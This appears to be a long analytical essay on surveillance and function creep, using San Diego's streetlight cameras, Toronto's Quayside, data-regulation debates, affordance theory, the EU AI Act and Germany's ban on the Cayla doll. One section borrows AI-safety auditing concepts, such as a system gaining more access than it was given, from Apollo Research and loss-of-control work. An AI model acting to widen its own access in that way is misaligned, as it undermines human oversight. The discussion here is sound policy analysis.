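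The council approved the deal unanimously on 13 December 2016. The local news site Voice of San Diego reports that the hearings lasted only a few minutes, that members asked mainly about maintenance and the loan's interest rate, and that nobody asked about the surveillance entry.

The city borrowed $19.9 million for the project and spent $11.8 million of it on the cameras, according to Voice of San Diego (2023). The $30 million often given as the project's cost was the most the city could borrow. The number of lights shrank. The San Diego City Attorney's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) gives about 8,600 LED replacements and 4,200 nodes. The city had installed about 3,200 of those nodes by August 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns*.

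### How the police came to use the cameras

In August 2018, twenty months after the vote, police arrested Jonathan Hernandez as he fled a fatal shooting in the Gaslamp Quarter. Officers looking for video the next day noticed a camera in the streetlight at the junction. Its footage showed that the dead man had first attacked Hernandez with a folding metal and wood sign, and prosecutors dropped the murder charge. The first known police use of the cameras had cleared a suspect, and the department understandably wanted more.

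The discovery was probably less accidental than it sounds. According to the San Diego City Attorney, the police met with other departments about using the streetlights to solve crimes a year and a half after the contract's approval, or around June 2018. The police had also wanted something similar for years. In 2010, they tried to connect to public and private cameras across the city, but most of the feeds didn't work with their software.

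The police published their own rules for the footage in March 2019. In a fact sheet issued that May, the City of San Diego said that police could request footage only for "investigations of serious crimes", but the police procedure made the severity of a crime just one of several considerations. Of the first 246 cases in which the police sought footage, 44 were murders or attempted murders and 79 were traffic incidents such as fatal collisions, but 11 were vandalism and one was illegal dumping. The dumping case is a smaller example of the same expansion, because the police had justified the tool by citing violent crime.

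The largest dispute came in 2020. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) reports that the police accessed streetlight data at least 35 times in five days during the Black Lives Matter protests of May and June. They were investigating vandalism, looting and destruction of property, including misdemeanours. There may well have been crimes to investigate, but cameras that record a crime during a protest also record peaceful protesters.

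The city let its contract expire in June 2020, and the council blocked further funding. By then GE had sold the technology to a Florida company, Ubicquia. Marx reports in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"* that Ubicquia's chief executive, Ian Aaron, offered the police continued free access even after the devices stopped collecting traffic and environmental data. "Clearly these are unprecedented times for law enforcement," he wrote, a few weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd. The mayor accepted, and for a time only the police used the sensors, which San Diego had bought to count cars and measure the weather.

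Protests continued, and in September 2020 the mayor ordered a complete shutdown. The city found it could not turn off the cameras without turning off the lights. Aaron replied that his company could write software for a switch but that "the units were not designed for this originally", and he wanted the city to pay its bills first. Eventually somebody cut the internet connection. The cameras kept recording, and police with a warrant could still copy footage from a node by hand until the equipment broke down.

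### Who knew about the cameras

The city never kept the cameras completely secret. When GE and the city announced the project in February 2017, they listed "public safety" among its aims (SoundThinking, press release, *San Diego to Deploy World's Largest Smart City IoT Platform with Current*, 2017). In July 2017, more than a year before the police first asked for footage, the local newspaper La Prensa San Diego ran *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*.

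However, officials told people much less than was in the documents. La Prensa San Diego found that staff had not mentioned cameras or microphones when the council voted on the project again that month, and four council offices said they had not been told about either in their briefings. The programme's manager told the newspaper that the devices did not capture video. A city spokesman then corrected her.

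Two councilmen who had voted for the project in 2016, Scott Sherman and Chris Cate, did not learn that the police were using the cameras until a Voice of San Diego reporter called them in 2019. Cate remembered surveillance coming up at a briefing, where he was assured that the police could not get the raw video and that another company held it. That company did hold the video, but it could give the police access.

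Erik Caldwell, the city's deputy chief operating officer, admitted that officials should have told the public and the council about the change. But he insisted to NBC San Diego that the streetlights were not a surveillance system, because nobody watched the video live. Caldwell defined surveillance by live viewing, while opponents worried about a record that the police could search afterwards, which is the kind of disagreement Koops has in mind.

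### A hidden change, or a contract nobody read

Marx treats the case as a hidden change of use. The city presented the project to residents as a climate measure, and most of them learned from the media in 2019 that it was filming them. The omissions from the staff presentations and the incorrect statement about video support this reading.

Goodman and Paul think the story can equally be told the other way round, as "No subterfuge, just surrender". In their view, the contract showed from the start that the police would probably use the network. It described the video service and gave GE ownership of the data the company derived from the sensors. The draft also gave GE a permanent licence to use the original sensor data, including video, as far as the law allowed. GE and the city denied that anyone had sold data. Goodman and Paul blame the lack of a watchdog to raise these points before the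 council signed.

The city attorney, Mara Elliott, also argued that the council had approved what it got, and her report italicized the words "public safety". That is a weak defence. A council member could have taken "public safety" to mean better lighting or safer crossings, and the February 2017 announcement mentioned helping emergency services, not giving detectives video.

Each reading is right about some of the people involved. The contract did not conceal the cameras, and anyone who read the whole packet could have foreseen the police use. But most of the council seems to have relied on the staff's presentation, which left the cameras out, and so could not have foreseen it. It is unclear whether the staff omitted them deliberately. Environmental officials may have thought of the cameras only as a way to count cars, and the programme manager's mistake about video suggests that she did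 not fully understand the equipment.

### The same argument in Toronto, before construction

In Toronto, the argument took place before anyone had installed the equipment. In October 2017 Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, won a competition to plan a neighbourhood on a 12-acre waterfront site called Quayside. It proposed sensors to help manage traffic, energy and other services. Critics immediately asked who would control the data and what else it could be used for. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser in October 2018 because Sidewalk Labs would not guarantee that every company collecting data there would remove people's identities at the source. Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent trust to oversee the data, but this did not satisfy the project's opponents, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued in 2019 to stop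 the project.

Sidewalk Labs attributed its withdrawal in May 2020 to the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so the campaign doesn't deserve all the credit. The timing of the dispute still mattered, because Torontonians could demand changes before any sensors were installed. By the time San Diegans had the same debate, the city had a loan to repay and the police had used the footage to solve murders. But an early debate requires people to argue about uses that may never happen, and a city could reject a useful project because of them.

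### What the view explains and whom it excuses

Unplanned expansion explains the timing in San Diego better than deliberate cover does. If the city had bought the lights as a pretext for police cameras, the police would presumably have had access and rules from the start, and would have wanted to choose the sites. But according to Elliott's report they had no part in choosing them, and the officer in charge of the programme said the cameras were not always in convenient places. The view also covers cases in which nobody stood to make money, such as Bornholm, where the police wanted to catch burglars. A theory about companies wanting data explains little about such cases.

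This view is less convincing as an account of what GE did. The company may not have planned for detectives to use the video, but it did plan for the nodes to gain more uses and users. In its draft contract, GE called them a "future proof" platform whose software it could upgrade remotely. GE offered the city a year of free data services, and in return the city agreed to introduce GE's representatives to other departments to help find money for continued use.

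The high-definition video is also hard to attribute to chance. GE intended the low-resolution feeds for the software, so the sharper ones were for people to watch. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch publication, notes that a side effect can be foreseen, since governments knew that the security measures that followed the attacks of 2001 would reduce privacy and accepted this for the sake of a supposedly higher interest.

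Kornweitz takes this objection furthest. He argues that makers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that calling the result "creep" wrongly presents a normal feature as an exception. He is right that the word leaves out the people responsible. In San Diego, GE chose the cameras, the police wrote the rules, Aaron offered free access and the mayor accepted it. The police also barred licence-plate readers from the streetlights in 2019, but city leaders dropped that limit when they approved the cameras' return in 2023.

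But repurposing is less inevitable than Kornweitz makes it sound. The Port of San Diego tried similar streetlight sensors and dismantled them after a year and a half because they cost too much and older methods of counting people and cars worked as well or better, according to Voice of San Diego. Portland, Oregon, used the same GE hardware and software as San Diego but kept no video, so its police had no footage to request. San Diego could have done the same by setting the storage time to zero. The city attorney's office explained this option to the council in November 2019, by which time the police had already viewed footage in more than 140 investigations.

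## The view that data is a fair price and only its use should be regulated

People who consider data a fair exchange for a useful service argue that nobody can tell in advance which recording will matter, so the law should let companies collect data and should punish those that use it harmfully. They can cite the video stored by San Diego's streetlights. Without it, the police could not have searched footage of the 2020 protests, but they also would not have found the recording that cleared Jonathan Hernandez.

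### What people get for their data

AI companies make a similar case for their products. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that glasses would become people's main computing devices because they pick up what the wearer sees and hears. By then OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, so someone who had once mentioned a nut allergy didn't have to repeat it when asking for a recipe.

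Google gave a more everyday example in January 2026, when it let customers connect their emails and photos to its Gemini assistant. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, described queuing in a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size or number plate. Gemini found the size and read the plate from one of his photos. The story shows that data can be useful in ways people didn't plan when they created it. But Woodward asked for the search himself, so his example doesn't show that a company should be free to reuse photos without asking.

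Data can also improve a product for everyone. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its Claude chatbot to let it train its models on their conversations, which it said would make the models safer and better at tasks such as coding. It keeps the chats of users who agree for up to five years. For other users, it normally deletes a chat within 30 days after the user does.

A free service also reaches people who could not afford a paid one. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers estimated in 2019 that the median American would want about $17,500 a year to give up search engines. That figure measures what people would lose without search, not how much data they should give up to use it.

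Sometimes users give up data in exchange for a product, and the data isn't used to improve that product. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements people see, though it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. Better-targeted advertisements don't improve the assistant's answers.

Other designs try to provide a personal service without giving the company the user's data. Apple processes many AI requests on the phone and says that the servers it uses for harder ones keep none of the data. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run its most capable models, which need more computing power than a phone has. If these systems work as described, an assistant can use a great deal of personal information without revealing much of it to the company.

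### What camera glasses do for blind people

A blind person may get far more from a camera than a sighted buyer does. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes how smart glasses can read out a letter, describe a room, recognise a person or identify a product. A phone can do much of this too, but someone carrying a cane and a shopping bag has no free hand to hold one. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) identifies this hands-free help as the key advantage.

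The trials are encouraging but small. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes one in which 13 blind or low-vision people used LifeInsight to ask visual questions in six everyday scenarios, and 63 of 78 attempts succeeded. In another, four blind people completed three paper forms with an assistant's help after some practice. Twelve people tested a system for using a public parcel locker's touchscreen and finding the right door, although the researchers only simulated the open door. Because these were set tasks, they are weak evidence about months of ordinary use.

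About one in five attempts failed in the LifeInsight trial, and errors matter more to people who can't check an answer by looking. A sighted person who hears the wrong dose read from a medicine bottle can check the label.

If a bystander objects to the camera in a blind person's glasses, the wearer can reasonably reply that a sighted person in the same place would have seen the bystander anyway. But a sighted person would not have sent a picture to a company, so the benefit to blind people justifies the camera and the description more clearly than it justifies the maker keeping the picture. *WhatsAI* (2025) presents a way to turn Meta's Ray-Ban glasses into a platform for other accessibility tools, so the description need not come from the company that makes the glasses.

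A defender of Meta could reply that the mass market makes the glasses affordable. They cost $299 when they went on sale in 2023, while specialised devices for blind people have cost thousands. It is unclear how much of that difference is due to expected income from data and how much to selling to millions of sighted people.

### Why some privacy experts gave up on consent

The case for regulating use came partly from specialists in privacy law. Most data-protection laws follow guidelines published in 1980 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under these guidelines, an organisation should state why it is collecting data, usually get the person's consent, and use the data only for that purpose. Cate and Mayer-Schönberger (2013) warned in *Notice and Consent in a World of Big Data* that overuse of consent was causing growing problems.

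They then worked with Peter Cullen of Microsoft on a replacement. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (Cate, Cullen and Mayer-Schönberger, 2014) cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies of just the most popular websites would take 244 hours a year. Even a person who read them all could usually only accept the terms or go without the service. Narrow terms rule out valuable research that nobody had thought of when the terms were written, so companies write broad ones that permit almost anything. *At DPC*, a report from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, quotes Mayer-Schönberger as saying that people's legal control over their data had become "a formality devoid of meaning and import".

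Under the proposed principles, a company "uses" data when it relies on the data to assess someone, infers other personal data from it, or passes it to a third party. Collecting or storing data does not count as use. Before each use, the company would weigh the likely benefits, the likely harm and the safeguards in place. Uses that do little or no harm could go ahead with basic protections, while the law would forbid those likely to cause serious harm, such as physical injury. Other uses would need safeguards suited to the risk.

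A smart-speaker company could therefore keep ten years of recordings without asking again, provided customers could reasonably expect to be recorded and the company kept the recordings secure. If it used the sound of coughing to infer that someone was ill, it would have to justify the inference. The principles also forbid collecting data through deception or in ways people could neither notice nor expect, a rule the Brightest Flashlight app would have broken.

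Which uses would be restricted depends on the definition of harm. Cate and colleagues count damage to reputation and excessive intrusion into private life, but exclude the "rational and reasonable impact" of accurate, relevant data. A customer who pays more for insurance because a speaker correctly heard them coughing might not have been harmed under this definition.

### The technical case against limiting collection

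*Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It distinguishes data that a computer creates for a purpose, such as a text message, from data that a sensor takes from the physical world. Sensors can't be very selective, so a camera that detects when an elderly person falls also films visitors. PCAST calls such collection in the home "benign" because people will want products that need it, though it adds that the data "practically cry out for secondary uses".

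PCAST also argues that nobody can reliably recognise sensitive data when it is collected, because a later algorithm or a second dataset may reveal something new. It advises governments to assume that data is permanent once it exists, since copies are hard to erase. It therefore recommends that policy focus on cases where a program acts on data in a way that could harm someone.

The two proposals treat inferences differently, which matters for AI. Cate and colleagues count an inference about a person as a use of data, but PCAST doubts that regulators can control inferences until somebody publishes them or acts on them. If a company worked out which of its customers were pregnant but neither published nor acted on the results, it would have used their data under Cate and colleagues' proposal but not under PCAST's.

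Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, wanted less regulation than either. In *The Internet of Things and Wearable Technology*, Thierer (2014) argued that new devices should be legal by default and that anyone seeking to restrict them should have to show real harm. People wearing camera glasses can't get consent from everyone on the pavement, so he considered limits on particular uses, such as wearing them in locker rooms or while driving. But he warned that broad limits on use could amount to a ban. In *The Connected World*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Thierer (2015) objected that a uniform duty to minimise data "could limit many life-enriching innovations", and preferred to rely on existing remedies such as privacy lawsuits and laws against voyeurism. These remedies offer little to someone filmed on a bus by a stranger's glasses, because that person probably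 won't know who has the footage.

### How rules on use would work

The United States already restricts some uses of data. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits the decisions for which companies may use credit data, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic data. Such laws can be clear, but a list of forbidden uses has gaps, such as the genetics law's omission of life insurance.

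In both laws the government decides what is acceptable. O'Reilly reports that Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, fears that newer proposals would let businesses judge their own uses, and that businesses would then collect everything they could. IAPP's *So glad you didn't say that*, a reply to Mayer-Schönberger, likewise objects that the company would decide which secondary uses were acceptable. Cate and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they want each country to decide which uses to permit through an open process and to give regulators the power to check. But a company would still make the first assessment of its own plans.

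PCAST hoped that technology would help regulate how data is used, with rules attached to each copy and automatic logs recording who used it and why. The council accepted that this would work only if violators faced penalties. It also suggested that consumers choose a privacy profile from an organisation they trust, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which would then vet apps for them.

AI could do some of that vetting. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, asked 11 experts and 26 potential users about an imaginary assistant that makes privacy decisions for its owner. Participants liked the idea of saving time, but users also wanted the assistant to get their approval before acting, which would leave them with much of the work. The users all came from one Dutch law faculty, so other people might be more willing to delegate.

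### Nissenbaum's objection: the collector keeps the power

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks that regulating only use would concede too much. In *Deregulating Collection* (2017), she calls the position "big data exceptionalism" and finds it suspiciously convenient for dominant companies. Her suspicion has some basis, since Microsoft sponsored the discussions that led to Cate and colleagues' proposal, and PCAST's privacy working group included Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive. Industry involvement is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

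Helen Nissenbaum's main objection to this view is about power. In *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (2016), Schneier traces the objection to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Pettit's usual example is a slave with a kind master. Nissenbaum applied this idea to data in a lecture described in The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016), arguing that merely holding data gives a company or government power over people.

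PCAST unintentionally gives a good example. It imagines a future traveller, Taylor Rodriguez, whose light fittings contain cameras that film her dressing and packing every day. She lets the airport use this data for security, which is a condition of using its transit system, and boards her plane without queuing. Nobody in the story misuses the film, but PCAST admits that her world "seems creepy to us". On Nissenbaum's view, Taylor is unfree because she depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the cameras.

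A defender can answer that the law would control the companies. Nissenbaum objects to arbitrary power, and a company that faces certain punishment for misusing film doesn't have arbitrary power over the people in it. Her argument therefore depends partly on whether such rules hold. Sweden gradually loosened the limits on its cable surveillance, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. When a government drops a limit on use, it exposes everything already stored, whereas dropping a limit on collection affects only future data. But limiting collection also means there is less data to help medical researchers and innocent suspects.

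Another of Nissenbaum's examples is weaker. In 2010 it emerged that Google's Street View vehicles had picked up unencrypted Wi-Fi signals while photographing streets, and she argues that her opponents would have to accept this. That may be true of PCAST, but Cate and colleagues would forbid it as hidden collection. Stored data also creates risks beyond the uses a company plans. Thieves can steal it, an employee can look up a former partner, and the police can demand a copy. Brookman and Hans (2013) therefore argue in *Why Collection Matters* that consumers have a legitimate interest in collection itself.

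PCAST thinks enforcing limits on collection would require "severe and economically damaging measures". Nissenbaum replies that fraud is also hard to stop, and governments still try. She adds that even the European Union has had little success in controlling how companies use data. But the EU also restricts collection, so its record doesn't clearly support either approach.

### Purpose limitation and conditional consent in Europe

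The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers both collection and use. An organisation must have a specific purpose and collect no more personal data than that purpose requires. It may reuse the data for a compatible purpose. To judge compatibility, it must consider:

- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
- the context of the collection, including its relationship with the person
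- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

If the new purpose fails this test, the organisation needs new consent or a law that allows the reuse. A smart speaker company that collected recordings to answer requests could probably use some of them to find out why the speaker got some requests wrong, but it could not sell insurers a list of customers who cough without new consent or a law that allows it.

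The GDPR also treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original reason for collecting data, if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. This weakens the complaint that purpose limitation blocks unforeseen good uses. Cate and colleagues mention using search records to find dangerous drug interactions and map flu outbreaks, and European law allows for such research. The flu example is also less convincing now, because Google's estimates were far too high in the winter of 2012–13 and the company stopped publishing them in 2015.

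The legality of commercial reuse is harder to predict. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, many of them written years earlier with no thought of AI. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because users could object. Companies planning new products may find this flexible test too uncertain, and users may find it too lenient.

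The GDPR also limits what a company can demand in exchange for a service. Consent must be freely given, and anyone judging this must take "utmost account" of whether the company made the service conditional on data it didn't need. This rule became important after Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook in 2019 to stop combining users' data from other apps and websites without their voluntary consent.

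The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in July 2023. It held that Meta could rely on its contract with users only for data processing that was objectively indispensable to the service, and it doubted that personalised content met that standard. It also held that users should not have to expect personalised advertising without their consent just because Facebook was free. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without losing the whole service. If necessary, the company may charge an "appropriate fee" for an equivalent version without that processing.

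In November 2023, Meta began charging Europeans from €9.99 a month for versions of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. In April 2025, the European Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act because people who would not pay had not been offered a version that used less of their data. By then, Meta had added a free version with less personalised advertisements. The argument about free services applies here too, since a right to pay with money is of little use to people who cannot afford it.

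### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about values. A person who shares Pettit's idea of freedom will object to a huge store of home recordings even if nobody misuses it. But the fair-price view also rests on factual claims, such as that services need the data. If a fall detector works just as well when it analyses video at home and sends out only an alert, PCAST's argument justifies installing the camera but not uploading the video.

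The view also depends on buyers understanding the exchange. But its defenders' best argument against relying on consent is that hardly anyone reads or understands the terms, and the same fact makes it hard to say that buyers agreed to a fair price. Cate and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they judge uses by benefit and harm. The problem is more serious for Thierer, who objects to privacy rules that override people's choices.

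Finally, someone has to catch harmful uses. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the US government accused it of targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. More than 140 million people had provided such details between 2013 and 2019. Regulators punished the misuse only years after it began, and after Twitter had disclosed it. The automatic logs that PCAST proposed might have exposed it sooner if someone outside the company had a right to read them.

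## The view that a product should be judged by everything it can do

Rules that apply only to harmful uses will often work slowly. Twitter's misuse of security phone numbers, for example, went unpunished for years. People who judge a product by everything it can do want to act before anyone misuses it. In San Diego this would have meant reading the streetlight contract in 2016 and noticing that each node could record video for people to watch. It would not have mattered whether GE, the city or the police planned to watch it.

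Judging a product by everything it can do avoids the main difficulty of the cover view, which is proving what a company wanted. But it has its own difficulty, because someone could use almost any device with a microphone to spy on other people.

### From climbable stairs to hidden affordances

The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the idea of affordances in a 1979 book on visual perception. He defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, find three properties in his account. An affordance depends on what a particular actor can do, exists whether or not the actor notices it, and stays the same when the actor's needs change. A shelf that supports a cat may collapse under a child. If it holds the child, it affords support, even if the carpenter meant it only for books.

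Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in the 1980s and changed its meaning. He wanted to know how people work out what to do with an object, so he used the word to cover the clue as well as the possible action. McGrenere and Ho illustrate the difference with a door that has no handle or push plate. Under Gibson's definition, the door affords opening to anyone who can open it, but under Norman's original usage it doesn't until something shows people how. Norman later separated real affordances from perceived ones, and in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999) he complained about designers who said things like "I put an affordance there". Gibson's definition suits the study of surveillance better, since Norman's would leave out anything a product can do that the buyer can't see.

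Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, accommodated both ideas by separating an affordance from the information about it. People can see a perceptible affordance, such as a handle that can be pulled. A false affordance suggests an action that isn't possible, like the handle of a locked door. A hidden affordance exists without any sign of it. Gaver's example is a pit covered with brush, which still affords falling. The microphone that Google left out of Nest Secure's specifications was hidden in this sense.

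Gaver also described how affordances build on one another. Someone who grasps a door handle discovers that it turns, and turning it lets them pull the door open. He called an affordance "nested" when it is a means to another, as pulling the handle is a means to opening the door. An inspector who examined only the handle would learn that it moves, but not what is behind the door.

The sociologist Jenny Davis told Laddapong (2021), in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that we should ask what a technology affords, and also how, for whom and under what circumstances. What a function affords a person depends on whether they know about it, have the skill to use it, and have social or institutional support for using it. For example, a detective and a burglar may both want a street's video, but the detective has institutional support and can ask for it openly.

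Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, criticised the "false binary" in which an object either affords something or doesn't. They say that objects request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. These verbs describe how far a design pushes people towards an action or away from it. For example, a camera encourages sharing if it sends clips to the police unless its owner finds the right setting, but only allows sharing if the owner has to choose and send each clip.

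What a product can do also depends on its surroundings. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats an affordance mathematically as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment. The same doorbell camera lets its owner watch the neighbours on a terraced street but not on a remote farm.

### What a system could do and what it can do now

Researchers in AI safety have borrowed the word for a related problem. In 2023 Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, proposed a framework for auditing such systems. The framework deals with catastrophic risk from the most advanced systems, but some of its distinctions are also useful for assessing doorbells and speakers.

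*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) defines a system's absolute capabilities as everything it could do if it had any access it needed. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the access it has now. A model may know how to browse the web but can't do so without an internet connection. Its reachable capabilities include its contextual ones and whatever it could do after gaining more access from its current position. For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers might be able to browse to an online calculator.

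The framework uses "available affordances" to mean the access an AI system has, so the system takes the place of Gibson's animal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term in the same way. In its example, a system can contact people by email only if someone connects it to email. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) instead counts an AI agent's components and design as affordances, and actions such as running code as capabilities.

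In Apollo's terms, Nest Secure's unused microphone gave it the absolute capability to pick up speech, but not the contextual capability. The capability was reachable for Google but not for the owner.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances, such as a new tool, a wider release or the removal of a safeguard. A similar rule for consumer products would require a new review when a maker connects a camera to the cameras next door, even if the camera stays the same.

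Swedish surveillance law shows what can happen without such reviews. According to Verfassungsblog, lawmakers repeatedly reused, almost word for word, an old judgement that records of who phoned whom are much less sensitive than the calls themselves. That may have been reasonable for landlines in the 1960s, but mobile phone records also show where people are, minute by minute. The police could therefore learn far more from what the law still treated as the same kind of data.

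The framework also distinguishes what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. For a camera, the nearest equivalent to a propensity is the conduct of the company that controls it. A company with a good record may deserve more trust, but control of a product can pass to another company. San Diego bought its streetlights from GE, and less than four years later a different company was offering the police free access.

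### Three modest functions and one way to follow a person

Suppose a company sells a home camera with three functions. Motion alerts tell the owner when something moves outside, and the camera saves a timed clip. Without motion alerts, the camera shows only a live picture. Face labels let the owner attach a name to a face, so that alerts can include the name of whoever has arrived. A search function looks for matches to a picture or label on the cameras of neighbours who have joined the scheme. The company advertises the search function as a way to find lost dogs.

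| Functions in use (invented product) | Modest use | What someone could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motion alerts | Know when a parcel arrives | When something passed one house |
| Face labels | Know which relative is at the door | Who is in front of one camera now |
| Search | Find a lost dog | Where on the street something similar is now |
| Alerts and labels | Check that a child got home from school | When a named person passes one house |
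| Alerts and search | See which way a bicycle thief went | An unnamed person's route, until a change of coat |
| Labels and search | Find a confused grandparent who has wandered off | Where on the street a named person is now |
| All three | Find out where that grandparent went earlier | A named person's movements along the street, day after day |

Anna lives at number 4. A neighbour at number 10 labelled her face when she once came round for coffee. One Tuesday he searches for the label and finds her outside number 4 at 8.02, number 10 at 8.03 and number 22 at 8.05. At 8.07 a camera at number 30 shows her going into the clinic opposite. After a month of such searches, he knows that she goes there every week.

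A reviewer who assessed each function separately could reasonably approve them all. Motion alerts don't identify anyone, a face label tells the owner little that the picture doesn't, and a search for a dog involves no names. Following Anna requires combining a time from the alerts, a name from the labels and a place from the search, so separate reviews wouldn't reveal that the product can do it.

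Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, make the same argument about AI assistants and call the effect "compositional leakage". A calendar entry, an earlier conversation and a later recommendation may each look harmless but together reveal that someone is having medical treatment. They argue that every component could pass its own privacy evaluation while the whole system exposed the user. Their position paper uses examples and other researchers' tests to explain how this can happen, but it does not measure how often it does.

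Anna was walking down a public street, and nosy neighbours have always existed, but the product has removed the effort and embarrassment that used to protect her. If the man at number 10 had to ask 12 households for their footage, and each spent 20 minutes looking through it, he would use up four hours of other people's time. All 12 households would also know that he was asking about Anna. The search function lets him find her in a few seconds without anyone knowing.

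Under this argument, the company can keep all three functions. It could make the search accept only pictures of animals, which would break the link between Anna's name and the other cameras. A later update could restore that link, so a software restriction is worth less than one the maker can't reverse.

In practice, a reviewer also has to choose which combinations of functions to examine. Three functions can form four combinations of two or more, but ten can form 1,013, and most of those would reveal nothing new.

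### Laws that look to purpose

Much of the European Union's AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Systems for certain listed purposes, such as sorting job applications or identifying people at a distance, count as high-risk and carry heavier duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for listed systems until December 2027 at the latest, without changing the test of purpose.

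A purpose test is predictable, because a company can check whether its product's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. The test can also still apply when a product gets a new owner or use. If a security firm took over the dog search and sold it to track shoplifters by their faces, the firm would take on the duties of a high-risk provider. But the maker writes most of the documents that define the purpose, and searching for lost dogs is not on the list.

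The face labels might count as high-risk, since they identify people at a distance. The maker would then also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse arising from interaction with other systems. This comes close to the argument from combination. However, the duty applies only to high-risk systems, so if none of a product's functions were on the high-risk list, its maker would not have to consider what they do together.

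The Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, more by capability. Its rules for these models apply to any model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider sells it. Providers of the most capable models must also test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is easy to measure but does not reflect what a model is connected to. When the Commission considers adding a smaller model to this group, it can take into account the model's access to tools, which is closer to Apollo's idea.

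The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should start with the company, for example by covering any AI developer that spends more than a set amount on research or computing. The proposal is for frontier AI, but the invented camera is similar in that the company's servers connect the cameras, so an inspector who examined only one camera would miss most of what the company can do.

Since 1968, the United States has banned making, selling or possessing a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The Senate committee behind the law gave examples such as a transmitter in a martini olive, and said the ban would not cover a device merely because it was small or could be adapted for eavesdropping. In 2014, the man who sold StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly monitored calls and messages, pleaded guilty under this law and was fined $500,000.

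US law bans devices that are "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The ban applied to StealthGenie, a phone app with little use apart from spying. But "primarily" means that a product's uses must be compared, so the more useful its ordinary function is, the less likely its maker is to be liable. Nearly every product that combines a useful function with hidden data collection would fall outside the ban. The ban also covers only communications, so it would not apply to a camera that records silent video.

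### How Germany banned a talking doll

German law treats useful functions in almost the opposite way. My Friend Cayla, a doll sold in Germany from 2014, answered children's questions. Its microphone picked up speech within about a metre and sent it by Bluetooth to a nearby phone. An app on the phone passed the recording to a server in the United States, which analysed the speech and returned an answer for the doll to speak. A pendant around Cayla's neck lit up when the microphone was on, but users could turn the light off in the app, and it didn't work with some Android phones.

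On 17 February 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator announced that the Cayla doll was illegal. Bundesnetzagentur (2017) warned that the doll could transmit private conversations without the parents' knowledge and that a company could use it to advertise to the family. If the maker had not secured the Bluetooth connection, anyone nearby could listen in. The regulator based its decision on the doll's abilities and its disguise, and did not claim that anybody had done these things. It told parents to destroy the doll but planned no proceedings against them (Conradis, 2017).

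The ban dates from 1986, when legislators were worried about microphones in lighters and pens. It applied to transmitters that imitate another object, or are hidden in an everyday one, and are therefore particularly suitable for secret listening or filming. Breaking it deliberately could mean two years in prison. In *§ 90 TKG* (2017), which examines how the ban applied to smart devices, the lawyer Thomas Schwenke explains that the state acted against the devices themselves because victims of secret recording rarely discover it and can seldom prove it.

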